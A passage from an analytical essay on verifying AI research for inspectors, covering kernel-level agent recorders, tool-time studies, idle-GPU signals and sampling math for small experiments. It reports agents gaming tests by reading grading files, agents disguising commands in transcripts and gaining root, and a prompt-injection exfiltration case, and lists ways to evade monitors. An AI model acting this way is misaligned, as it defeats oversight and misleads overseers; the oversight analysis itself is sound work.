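A second language model reads the linked record and writes an assessment of anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues write that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they do not measure how often the links are correct. Links inferred from timing and matching text could easily be wrong when two commands run on the same file at the same moment. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a rival tool, make a similar criticism in *AgentLoupe*.

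### The case studies and the overhead

In the first of three case studies, an agent had to download and build a C program. The program's instructions directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent followed the prompt by reading the system's file of user accounts and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its task. A full transcript would probably have contained the command too, but the kernel events confirmed that the agent had read the file and opened the connection.

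The second case adds less, because an ordinary framework log would also have shown the problem. A research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight detected the repeated calls, and the second model identified the loop.

In the third case, six coding agents worked on one project and produced 3,153 events after merging. The record showed agents waiting for one another and retrying because they had locked the same files, which is harder to see from separate transcripts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles would have saved time, but did not test this. One of the tool's developers, 云微, describes what appears to be the same case in *AgentSight* on the DEV website, but with three agents and 12,847 events, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Zheng and colleagues also do not report how often the second model flags a harmless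 run.

Zheng and colleagues advertise an overhead below 3% for AgentSight. They ran Claude Code on a Linux server on three tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time needed to understand a code repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling a project. The average is 2.9%, but the overhead exceeded 3% on two of the three tasks. Bao and colleagues later measured 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, with five runs each, which also averages 2.9%.

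With so few runs, much of the difference between tasks could be due to chance. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested other system recorders in 12 comparisons of ten runs each. In eight of them, the agent was faster with the recorder on, which can only be noise. Recording evidently slows coding work only slightly. None of these tests involved training a model, though, and a training job that opens thousands of small data files might slow down more.

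### One tool call and the activity beneath it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an agent's sandbox has its own GPU, and the project folder contains a script called `prepare.sh`. The agent runs the script without opening it. The framework logs one shell call, `bash prepare.sh`, which lasts 24 minutes and returns "done".

| Time | Event | Framework log | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The shell starts `prepare.sh` | Yes | Yes |
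| 14:02 | The script starts `curl`, which connects to a dataset host | No | Yes |
| 14:02 | `curl` creates `extra.jsonl` | No | Yes |
| 14:03 | `clean.py` starts, opens `extra.jsonl` and creates `train.jsonl` | No | Yes |
| 14:05 | `train.py` starts and opens `train.jsonl` and `base.ckpt` | No | Yes |
| 14:05 | `train.py` opens the GPU's device file | No | Yes |
| 14:25 | `train.py` creates `new.ckpt` | No | Yes |
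| 14:26 | The script prints "done" and ends | Yes | The end of the process, but not the text |

The download, the data cleaning, the training job, its use of the GPU and the new checkpoint appear only in the kernel record. An inspector could learn from this record that a 20-minute training run took place, which checkpoint it started from and which file it trained on. Experiment OS would hold the same facts if the agent had used the registered tools, but the kernel record holds them whether or not the agent uses those tools.

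Timing and content would both link the model's reply to `prepare.sh`, because the reply names the script and the shell starts it almost at once. Only ancestry, the third of AgentSight's signals, would link the reply to the training job, which begins three minutes later and runs `train.py`, a script the reply never mentions. AgentSight would make that link by following the chain of parent processes from `train.py` back to the shell.

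Bühler and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. Their system, AgentSpy, runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records its system calls and network traffic. One agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its transcript contained one piece of code that looked up titles in Crossref, a database of publications, but AgentSpy recorded 35 connections for seven titles. In another example, the researchers added a malicious script to the agent's instructions. The transcript would show one successful tool call, but the system calls showed a program opening the user's private key and then connecting to an outside server.

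They also examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In six of these, the agent read the grading files in at least one run, and in two it ran the benchmark's own solution script, but neither behavior was visible in the test results.

### Work outside the process tree

Process ancestry doesn't link work to the agent when a program outside the agent's process tree starts it. In the earlier learning-rate example, the agent submitted job 48213 to Slurm, and the job began three minutes later. Slurm launched `train.py`, so the process was not a descendant of the agent, and the delay was far longer than half a second. AgentSight's filter would drop the job's events even if the job ran on the agent's machine. This is a serious gap for AI research because large experiments normally run as queued jobs.

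AgentLoupe tries to close the gap by labelling files. It gives each new prompt a label, which passes to every process the agent starts. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file receives the label, and any process that later opens the file inherits the label too. Bao and colleagues tested this with an agent that installed an hourly task for an attacker. An hour later the system's scheduler, which is unrelated to the agent's processes, ran the task and opened a network connection. AgentLoupe traced that connection back to the conversation in which the agent had installed the task. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it could not do this, but they did not run the two tools side by side on the attack.

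Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a shared settings file, every program that reads the file may appear to be doing the agent's work. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many links it misses or wrongly adds. AgentLoupe's overhead was higher than AgentSight's on two of the three tasks, reaching 8%.

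Agent-Warden passes labels through files in a similar way but does not read the model's traffic. Both of its versions reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs of a scripted test on two types of processor. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a reboot erases the labels and that a memory shortage can erase them too. Their tool also misses memory-mapped files, which a program reads as though they were already in its memory. Programs often load training data this way.

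Both tools keep their labels in the kernel of one machine. If the agent writes a training file to a shared disk and a job on another machine reads it, the second kernel has no label to pass on. The second machine needs its own recorder, and an inspector has to join the two records by job number, file path and time. If nobody recorded the second machine, the inspector can see that the job was submitted but not what it did afterward.

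### How little a system call says about research

As in the learning-rate example, the kernel record shows that `train.py` ran but not what it was testing. If `prepare.sh` passed a learning rate on the command line, the recorder could capture it with the `execve` call. If the rate was written inside `train.py`, the record would contain only the file's name. A permitted training method and a forbidden one could open the same files in the same order and so look the same in the record. The loss might never appear, because the kernel handles it like any other output.

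AgentSight's copy of the model traffic fills some of this gap, since it will usually include any training code the agent wrote itself. It helps less with scripts that people wrote earlier and the agent never opened. An inspector would want the recorder to save copies of the programs that ran, or at least their hashes, so that someone could check the code afterwards.

AgentSpy's security test shows that a set of rules can miss malicious actions that look ordinary. AgentSpy detected 14 of 18 malicious actions that an agent carried out, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. The four it missed all changed the settings of Git, a tool for managing code, inside the folder where the agent had permission to work. Rules about forbidden files and network addresses would have the same trouble detecting a forbidden experiment that used only the project's usual data and folders.

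### Tampering by the agent

Zheng and colleagues describe AgentSight as "enforcing observation at tamper-proof boundaries" instead of trusting the agent to cooperate. An earlier project page by the tool's developers, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, calls it tamper-resistant and lists root privileges among its requirements. Root is the Linux administrator account and can change almost anything on the machine, so the strength of the claim depends on who has root access.

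AgentSight's probes run as root while the agent runs as an ordinary user, according to the current documentation (eunomia-bpf, *agentsight 1.0.29*). The agent could therefore write a false report or interfere with its framework's log, but it could not remove the probes. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same argument for another eBPF tool. Such a recorder could have helped with the OpenAI agents that made their transcripts show one command while the machine ran another, because the kernel would still have handled any program the disguised command started.

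The protection ends if the agent gains root. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that it has not, but OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to an internal server, so the assumption is unsafe for capable agents. Even without root, an agent could escape AgentSight's filter by scheduling work for later. It could also put misleading text where the second model will read it, although a person could still check the raw events.

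Another weakness is that AgentSight by default saves each recording as a database file in the current folder. On Linux, a user who controls a folder can generally delete files in it, even files that belong to root. An agent working in that folder might be able to delete the record without interfering with the recorder. Saving the file somewhere the agent's account cannot write, or sending events to another machine as they occur, would fix this. With those precautions, AgentSight can fairly be called "tamper-resistant" against an agent without root, but "tamper-proof" is too strong.

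### Tampering by the developer

The claim gives an inspector almost no protection against a dishonest developer, whose administrators already have root access. They could stop AgentSight, narrow its filter, edit the database or install a modified version that ignores certain programs. Other system recorders have the same weakness. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists a privilege that lets its holder turn kernel auditing on or off and change its rules. The developer could also run the experiment on a machine without a recorder.

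Some gaps could arise without any intent to hide. According to its documentation, AgentSight cannot extract model messages from the network traffic of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, partly because Cursor sends them in a binary format that AgentSight does not interpret. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor saves. If a developer's internal framework used a similar format, AgentSight would still record the kernel events, but the inspector would depend on the framework's own files for the prompts needed to interpret them. The inspector might also find it hard to tell whether the developer chose the format for sound engineering reasons or to evade inspection.

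None of these systems was designed to resist tampering by the machine's owner. Cui and colleagues require trust in the kernel and in the privileged program that loads the recorder, and Bühler and colleagues assume that the host operating system is benign. Signed logs would reveal later edits, but not what happened while the recorder was off. An inspector could rely on the record only if someone other than the developer controlled the recorder and could confirm that it was running on every relevant machine. Developers may resist this to protect confidential information, since AgentSight's database may contain the company's prompts, file paths and internal server addresses.

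## Measurements of agent work that runs on ordinary processors

Developers might object less to accelerator-level logging than to a recorder like AgentSight, because a log of chip utilisation and power contains no prompts or file names. But such a log covers only work that runs on accelerators. When an agent searches a folder, runs a data-cleaning script or extracts text from a web page, the work usually runs on a CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor in every computer. Several groups have measured how much of an agent's time this kind of work takes. They mostly wanted to build faster or cheaper servers, so an inspector would need to do some interpretation before using their figures.

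### Tool time in five agent systems

In the first version of *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025) timed five agent systems on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an NVIDIA B200 GPU. They measured how much of each task's latency, the time from request to answer, came from tools and how much came from model inference (running the model to produce text).

| System and task | Tools | Time spent on tools |
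|---|---|---|
| Haystack, answering questions from documents | Search of a 305 GB collection of web text | 84.5% to 90.6% of latency |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, coding | Shell commands and Python | 43.8% to 78.7% of latency |
| LangChain, answering questions from the web | Web search and a summariser | Up to 4.2 seconds for search and 3.5 for summarising |
| ChemCrow, chemistry research | Literature search | 4.0 to 10.1 seconds, against 5.6 to 7.6 for the model's final reply |
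| Toolformer, mathematics | The WolframAlpha calculator | 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, against 1 second for the first model call |

The paper's headline figure, that tool processing on CPUs took up to 90.6% of latency, comes from Haystack. In the latest version, Raj and colleagues use two different machines, one with an Intel CPU and an RTX Pro 6000 GPU, the other with NVIDIA's Grace CPU and an H200 GPU. The maximum is now slightly lower, at 88% in the introduction and 89% in the results, again for document search. The new version also includes cases where inference took longer than the tools.

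Raj did the work as an intern at Intel, which sells CPUs and employs Wang. The general finding doesn't depend on their work, though. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested ten agent applications and found that the parts other than the model, such as sandboxes and search engines, often dominated both latency and cost.

### From a share of latency to a share of research

The 90.6% is a maximum from an unusual workload, so it should not be taken as the share of an agent's work that accelerator logs miss. Haystack used an exact search method on a collection too big for the GPU's memory, while the model answered in half a second or less. With a model that took five seconds, an eight-second search would make up only about 60% of the total time. Coding is the closest of the five tasks to AI research, and the tools' share of coding time averages 62% across the three benchmarks in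 the first version.

The slowest agent tasks can take much longer than typical ones. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) replayed an agent's recorded model replies on 39 command-line tasks, so that every run made the same tool calls, and subtracted the simulated GPU time. On a single CPU core, the median task took 11 seconds, the mean was 25 seconds, and the slowest 5% took about 90 seconds or more.

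The tools' share of latency also depends on how busy the machine is. When Raj and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the average time for a coding agent's shell commands rose by 94% on the Grace CPU, while average inference time on the H200 rose by only 6%. The tools' share therefore went up, although each agent was doing the same work.

Tool time isn't always CPU time either. WolframAlpha's calculations run on another company's servers, so the local machine was waiting for part of those 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. In the replay study, more than doubling the processor's clock speed shortened the median task by less than 15%, which suggests that calculation took up a small part of the task's time. But *AgentLens* (2026) compared agent frameworks and found that most tool calls kept more than one CPU core busy on average, with CrewAI as the clear exception. Both results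 could be right, since the tasks and the frameworks differed.

A bigger problem for AI research is that a latency study would count time spent waiting for a GPU job as tool time. In the earlier learning-rate example, the agent spent more than 20 of its 31 minutes waiting for job 48213, which ran on a GPU. None of the five systems Raj and colleagues chose was training a model, so their results can't show how time divides in a project that alternates between analysis and training.

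Even if measured perfectly, CPU time would be a poor measure of research effort, for the same reason that OpenAI's token counts are. An agent might need two seconds of inference to reject a training method, then ten minutes to unpack a dataset for the next idea. Tools would then account for more than 99% of the latency.

### 580 model calls and 552 tool invocations

Researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin used records from Microsoft's cloud and their own runs of open-source agent frameworks to count how often work moves between CPUs and GPUs. According to Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026), a single workload in the CORAL framework produced 580 model calls interleaved with 552 tool calls. The host CPU was lightly loaded for long periods, but its usage rose sharply when tools ran. Some GPUs were saturated while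 others were idle.

CORAL is probably the most relevant of the frameworks in these studies. *CORAL* (2026), which presumably describes the same software, presents a system for open-ended discovery in which agents work on a problem and submit their attempts to an automatic grader. The main costs in that paper are calling the model and running the grader.

The near-equal counts of model calls and tool executions don't distinguish research from other agent work. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues examined 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from June 2026. The sessions contained 761 million model calls, about 59 each, and these also matched tool executions almost one to one. The agent loop would produce that ratio in any field. CORAL's workload was about ten times longer than the average Copilot session, but a big software project could also produce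 a session that long.

### Research steps that need no accelerator of their own

A human researcher could do much of an AI project on an ordinary computer. An agent can do the same steps with ordinary software, but it also needs a model to direct them.

| Research step | Work on the CPU | Work by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | Downloading files, extracting and searching text | Choosing papers and interpreting them |
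| Writing and reviewing code | Editing files, compiling, running small tests | Writing the code and looking for faults |
| Cleaning data | Filtering, removing duplicates, converting formats | Writing the script, and sometimes judging examples |
| Analysing results | Extracting scores, calculating statistics, drawing graphs | Deciding what the results mean |
| Planning the next experiment | Almost none, apart from saving the plan | Nearly all of it |

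Measurements of coding agents fit the first few rows. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that agents built on Claude Code moved from reading and exploring towards editing, testing and running commands. In three of the frameworks that AgentLens examined, 40% to 58% of tool calls used `grep`, `cat` or `find`, simple commands for searching and displaying files. Python accounted for another 26% to 40%.

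A project could advance for days without using the GPUs in the developer's training cluster. Most ideas in AI eventually need a test on a trained model, though some tests are small enough for one GPU or a laptop. By the time a large training run appears in the accelerator log, agents may already have read the literature, rejected a dozen alternatives and written the code.

Unlike the other steps, planning happens almost entirely in the model, so logging the CPUs more thoroughly, for example with AgentSight's kernel events, would add very little evidence about it. That evidence would be in the model's output, and OpenAI's figures suggest that high-level planning takes up a very small share of that output.

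### Where the inference happens

*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent's own logic runs mainly on CPUs and sends its model calls to a separate serving system, where the model that directs the work runs on GPUs. The CPUs and GPUs can be in the same server or on different continents.

Outside researchers often rent the model from another company. In the study of ten agent applications, most of the workflows called models through Alibaba's cloud service. The CORAL agents called Claude through Anthropic's paid API, and a typical three-hour run by one agent on a math problem cost $30 to $60. An inspector who logged every accelerator in the building where those agents ran would have missed all their inference.

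Some sites have few GPUs for the amount of agent work they do. *SwarmX* (2026) describes a production cluster with several million CPU cores and nearly one thousand GPUs, or thousands of cores per GPU. Such a cluster might rank as minor under an agreement that bases the choice of inspection sites on accelerator counts.

When a company rents a model, the provider has its own records, which can help an inspector. The provider needs to know at least how much each customer used, so it can bill them, and it may also keep the prompts. A company that trained models in secret but rented another firm's agents would leave evidence with that firm. The leading developers mostly run their own models on machines they control, so another company may not have a copy of their records.

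Wherever the model runs, an accelerator log shows only that utilisation and power rise when the model processes a prompt and writes a reply, then fall when it finishes, unless other requests are waiting. Reading a paper on a forbidden training method and summarising a customer's contract could produce very similar bursts of activity. The serving system receives both as standard model calls, with no description of the project they belong to. It does receive the text of each prompt, so an inspector who wanted to know the purpose of the work would need the system's content logs, which raise the same confidentiality problem as AgentSight's database.

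### Idle gaps as a signal

The pauses between bursts might be informative even if the bursts don't identify the work. An agent that runs a tool stops calling the model until the result comes back. Raj and colleagues found that their CPU and GPU were busy in largely separate phases, and that the GPU was idle while the tools ran. If a GPU serves only one agent, an inspector could use the pauses to estimate when tools were running and for how long.

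*Idleness is Relative* (2026) analysed public records of agent sessions and found that agents stayed in busy or idle phases for extended periods, although the length of individual tool calls varied greatly. The researchers used this pattern to build a scheduler that ranks agents by the fraction of recent time they have spent in tool calls. The finding is good evidence that an agent's recent activity helps predict its next pause, but it doesn't show why the agent paused. A 20-minute gap could be due to a training job, a slow software build or a user being away.

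Idle gaps are much harder to find when several agents share a GPU. Suppose one agent keeps a GPU busy 30% of the time. If ten such agents share the GPU and pause independently, all ten will be paused together only 0.7¹⁰ of the time, or about 3%. With twenty agents, the figure is below 0.1%. Real agents are not fully independent, since several sub-agents may wait for the same result, but the gaps would still mostly disappear on a busy machine.

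*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) covers a production platform with more than 10,000 GPUs, where requests at night fell to 17.6% of their daytime level but GPU power fell only to 80%. An estimate of agent activity based on GPU power would have missed most of the drop.

Idle GPUs are also expensive, so engineers are working to keep them busy. Raj and colleagues propose running one group of requests on the GPU while the next group uses the CPU. The Azure and Texas researchers designed a server that places more agents on each GPU, and Network World reports that it freed about a third of the GPUs in their evaluation. If developers adopt these designs for ordinary commercial reasons, a signal based on idle time will weaken every year, even if no one tries to hide anything.

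The variety of agent sessions is a further obstacle. NVIDIA's *Solving Agentic AI Fleet Challenges with NVIDIA Vera CPU* reports that more than 97% of 163,594 agent sessions had "unique trajectory profiles". NVIDIA has a commercial reason to stress this, because it argues that such varied work makes it impractical to buy several kinds of specialised CPU and that customers should buy its general-purpose Vera CPU instead. I don't put much weight on the 97% because the post doesn't define a unique profile. If a profile includes the exact order and number of steps, almost any two long sessions will differ, even when the agents are doing the same job.

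NVIDIA's post gives a more useful example of a single session, in which a Claude Code agent worked for 33 minutes, mostly in a long sequence of dependent steps, with occasional bursts of sub-agents running in parallel. NVIDIA notes that a main agent frequently waits for such parallel work to finish. The sub-agents may be calling the model heavily during those waits, so GPU use can peak while the main agent is paused.

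Other measurements better support the claim that sessions vary. XPerf's developers point out that the model's output influences which steps come next, so the same request can lead to different sequences of calls. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tool call times ranged over several orders of magnitude. The 100 agent sandboxes it examined over an eight-hour working day were mostly idle, with sharp bursts of CPU use. AgentLens notes that frameworks differ in what they count as a tool call and how they run it, so changing the framework could alter the pattern of gaps more than changing the research topic.

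Software might still be able to recognise research sessions, because sessions that all differ can still fall into recognisable groups. An inspector would need research sessions to resemble each other and to differ from ordinary coding, and none of these studies tested whether they do. On present evidence, idle gaps could at best suggest that a GPU is serving agents rather than training a model, and only where few agents share it.

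Gaps may be more useful for checking an existing record. If a transcript contains a 24-minute tool call, the serving system should show no requests from that agent's main loop during that time. If a project made 580 model calls, the serving system should have 580 matching entries, and extra entries would suggest that some transcripts are missing. This check requires the serving system's list of individual requests, because agents that share a GPU can't be told apart from chip activity.

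Existing logs may not let an inspector match transcripts with model calls. The production records in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* covered both model servers and sandboxes but had no synchronised events connecting the two, so the researchers had to recreate the workloads in controlled experiments. The developer would have to give transcripts and model calls the same identifiers and synchronise their clocks before the work began.

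## Small experiments that accelerator logs can overlook

Work that runs on CPUs leaves little trace in an accelerator log, and an experiment that uses only a few accelerators can also go unnoticed. How much this matters to an inspector depends on how much computing power it takes to discover something useful about AI.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated this for two openly released language models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett also included the earlier models they build on, for a total of five, and listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training. A technique counted only if the developers had used it or cited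 it as the inspiration for something they used.

Barnett then went back to the paper that introduced each innovation and estimated the total number of arithmetic operations in its experiments, counting every model trained, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett also estimated the capacity of the researchers' hardware in operations per second. For the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, the estimated total was 4×10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. A single H100, a more recent NVIDIA chip, has more than ten times that machine's capacity.

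Half of the 36 innovations took no more than 10²¹ operations. Barnett also reports that about half needed less capacity than eight H100s, but this figure is less reliable because the paper's full list gives hardware for only 23 innovations, 13 of them below eight H100s. Of the 13 innovations with no hardware figure, 12 took more than 10²¹ operations, so their teams probably had bigger clusters.

Only ten innovations clearly meet both limits, but they include the Transformer and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the Transformer's main calculations. Several others needed hardly any training but many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, which spreads the data structures used in training a model across chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

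Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than they show. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and a team working under a limit might do the same work with less.

Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the number of operations required per innovation also rose about 2.5-fold a year, and all eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10²¹. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ in 2028.

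Small experiments can still produce techniques for the largest models. METR (2026) studied the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model on eight H100s as fast as possible. Training took 45 minutes when the contest began. An early record-setting run introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. METR warns that the public record includes only ideas that worked, so nobody knows how many failed runs came before them.

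### Looking for eight chips among 100,000

Suppose a developer runs an experiment of 10²¹ operations on eight H100s. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion operations per second, but training rarely reaches the maximum. At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum, the experiment takes:

10²¹ / (8 × 4×10¹⁴) = 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days

A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at the same rate does about 3.5×10²⁴ operations a day. The experiment amounts to about 0.03% of that, or 25 seconds of the whole cluster's time.

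An inspector could look for the experiment by checking chips at random. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed such a system for large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden run. Shavit did not intend the system for small-scale training, which people can often do on consumer GPUs.

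Even on monitored chips, the odds of finding a small job are poor. If the experiment occupies eight of 100,000 chips, each check has a probability of 0.00008 of landing on it. The chance that *n* checks all miss is (1 − 0.00008)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 37,000 checks. Larger jobs are far easier to find:

| Chips the job occupies, out of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
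|---|---|
| 8 | About 37,000 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 29 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector picks each chip independently and always recognises the experiment, and that the experiment is running on the same number of chips during every check. Fitting 37,000 checks into 3.6 days would mean one every eight seconds. If the inspector never checked the same chip twice, about 31,000 checks would be enough, but they would still cover nearly a third of the cluster. With independent picks, an inspector who recognised the experiment only half the time would need about 75,000 checks.

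False alarms would be a problem too. If 1% of the checks that should find nothing raised an alarm, the 37,000 checks would produce about 370 false alarms and, on average, three real hits.

These numbers matter most for slow or expensive checks, such as visiting a machine or rerunning part of its training. A utilisation log can cover every chip all the time, so it would include the experiment without any sampling, but the inspector would still have to find the experiment among everything else in the log.

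### Thresholds, routine jobs and unmonitored chips

A small experiment may escape attention because it falls below the reporting threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft that Scher uses as a model, calls for monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and also covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. The example experiment uses a tenth of those operations and half that capacity. An agreement could therefore forbid the research without requiring anyone to report the experiment.

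Only 12 of the 36 innovations Barnett examines took more than 10²² operations, and those totals often cover several training runs. The limit on clusters would apply to some of the others, such as the ZeRO tests, which used hardware equivalent to 50 H100s.

Thresholds that apply to each run separately can also miss a large project made of small runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company let Codex and Claude Code work on a version of the speedrun on otherwise idle chips. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 H200 hours. At 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, the average run used about 2×10¹⁸ operations, a five-thousandth of the draft agreement's threshold. The whole project used about 2×10²², or twice the threshold. A rule that added related runs together would have covered it, but someone would have to decide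 which runs were related. The obvious place to check is the agents' notes and run logs, which Prime Intellect published.

On a developer's own cluster, the monitoring software may record the job but show nothing that would prompt a closer look. If 1% of the 100,000 chips were running eight-chip experiments of this length, 125 experiments would be running at any moment and about 35 would finish every day. A lower reporting threshold would give the inspector more entries to read, but chip activity still would not show what each job was for.

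The developer could also use chips that nobody monitors. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who paid about $73 for roughly three hours on eight H100s. At that price, 3.6 days would cost about $2,100, less than a third of the cost of AI use on a single day in August for an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile. A cloud provider would have a record of the rental, but an inspector would first have to know which provider to ask.

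If the developer owns the chips, there may be no such record. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable, but Parshall (2026) argues in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that electricity data could reveal many sites with as few as 16 chips. Better logging rules would not help if the inspector doesn't know the machine exists.

### Research on one MacBook Pro

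Some research needs data-centre chips only to run the language model. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five projects that AI agents carried out, from choosing the question to revising the paper. The research agent was Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol. It consulted a second model about its choice of question, and a Claude agent reviewed its first draft. All the local computation ran on one MacBook Pro with 18 GB of memory and no separate GPU, while the language models ran as hosted services. Each first draft took the agents between 6.5 and 11.7 hours, not counting pauses for usage limits.

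Fujimura had steered the agents towards societal problems, so the five papers cover subjects such as wetlands and temperature forecasts, and none is about AI. In earlier development runs, when the instructions set the field as computer science, some agents chose AI topics. One tested whether AI agents check their work less when the results support their hypothesis. A similar set-up could therefore do some kinds of AI research, though it could not train a large model.

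Accelerator logs would have revealed almost nothing about these projects. The laptop had no data-centre accelerator to monitor, and the model providers' chips would have shown only inference, mixed with requests from other customers. The main evidence of the research was a set of records that the agent kept in its working folder under version control:

- plans and reasons for choosing the topic, which the agent committed (saved to the version history) before the experiments that used them
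- a timeline of events, with every input from a person or from the agent managing the project
- each claim in the paper, with its evidence and a note of whether the analysis was exploratory
- each API call, with the request, response and cost
- a description of the computing environment and the deadlines
- tags for the first draft and final version, and a list of file hashes
- a single command that regenerates the paper's numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model

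The reviewing agent used these records to rerun the analyses in every first draft and reproduced the reported numbers each time. It also found a serious problem in one of the wetland studies. Before seeing the results, the research agent had written a rule for when it must qualify its main finding. Control tests with scrambled data then produced changes as large as the real data did, but the draft's abstract presented the finding without the qualification. The reviewer could spot this because the rule was already in the record. The research agent then rewrote the result as unproven.

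The records also had gaps and errors. The research agent ran through a subscription, and each project made only one API call to the second model, so the list of API calls probably leaves out most of the model use. In three projects, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after its context was compacted, and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took the times from the managing agent's records instead.

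During Prime Intellect's speedrun, an AI monitor reported that Codex's best run had needed 3,027 training steps. Codex already had a run that needed 2,949, but the monitor missed it because Codex had not committed it.

File hashes also have limits, because they reveal a later edit only to someone who has an earlier copy of the hash list. Fujimura released the records, but a developer that kept everything on one laptop could change the files and their hashes together. An inspector might be able to check parts of the developer's account with the model provider or the websites that supplied the data. Neither would have the analysis that ran on the laptop, unless the agent had sent it to the model.

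### Ideas that need a larger test

Many ideas work in a small experiment and then fail in a large one, so a developer eventually has to use more chips to find out which are worth keeping. Senior Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer described this process in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Researchers try many ideas at small scale, where an experiment might take an hour or two. They test the promising ones at medium scale, then combine those that still work in larger experiments. Shazeer said that improvements fail to work well together about half the time, and that automating the search for ideas would not speed up experiments at the largest scale.

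Agents can already run early, small-scale experiments quickly. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%. Karpathy expects the leading companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then promote the best ideas to "increasingly larger scales".

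In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that the full value of the best ideas is visible only in large tests. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance. This factor was small and roughly constant at every scale for most of the techniques they tested, but it grew with scale for the Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

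Extrapolating to 1.3×10²² operations, which they take from the general trend among notable models as the training budget for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from an early form of the Transformer at 352 times. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, which researchers call Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7. With the smaller techniques included, the total was 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it:

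log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

The exact share is uncertain because it is extrapolated over a very wide range from models with at most 29 million parameters, but the general argument seems sound. If an idea looks modest in a small test, researchers may need a lot of compute to discover its value, which would make them easier for the inspector to notice.

Researchers can discover a technique at small scale even if it helps most at large scale. Barnett estimates that eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in about three and a half hours, but would need more than a year to repeat the Chinchilla experiments. Someone reading an accelerator log would easily have noticed the Chinchilla work, but could have mistaken the Transformer experiments for routine jobs.

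Improvements to training data may also be easy to find in small tests. In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast published experiments comparing data and model designs from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. At that size, better data reduced the compute needed for the same benchmark performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Eight H100s could complete one of these runs in under an hour. The article cautions that careful data selection may matter less for large models, so a developer might still want to confirm a result at scale. It also relays a suggestion that automated researchers would be well suited to this work, since they could train models on different data and compare them.

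Accelerator logs can therefore still capture some research that starts with small experiments, because it later needs larger tests. That share may be growing, since seven of the eight 2024 innovations on Barnett's list took more than 10²² operations. The logs capture less of the work behind a technique like Muon, which proved useful on eight chips before anyone used it in a large model.

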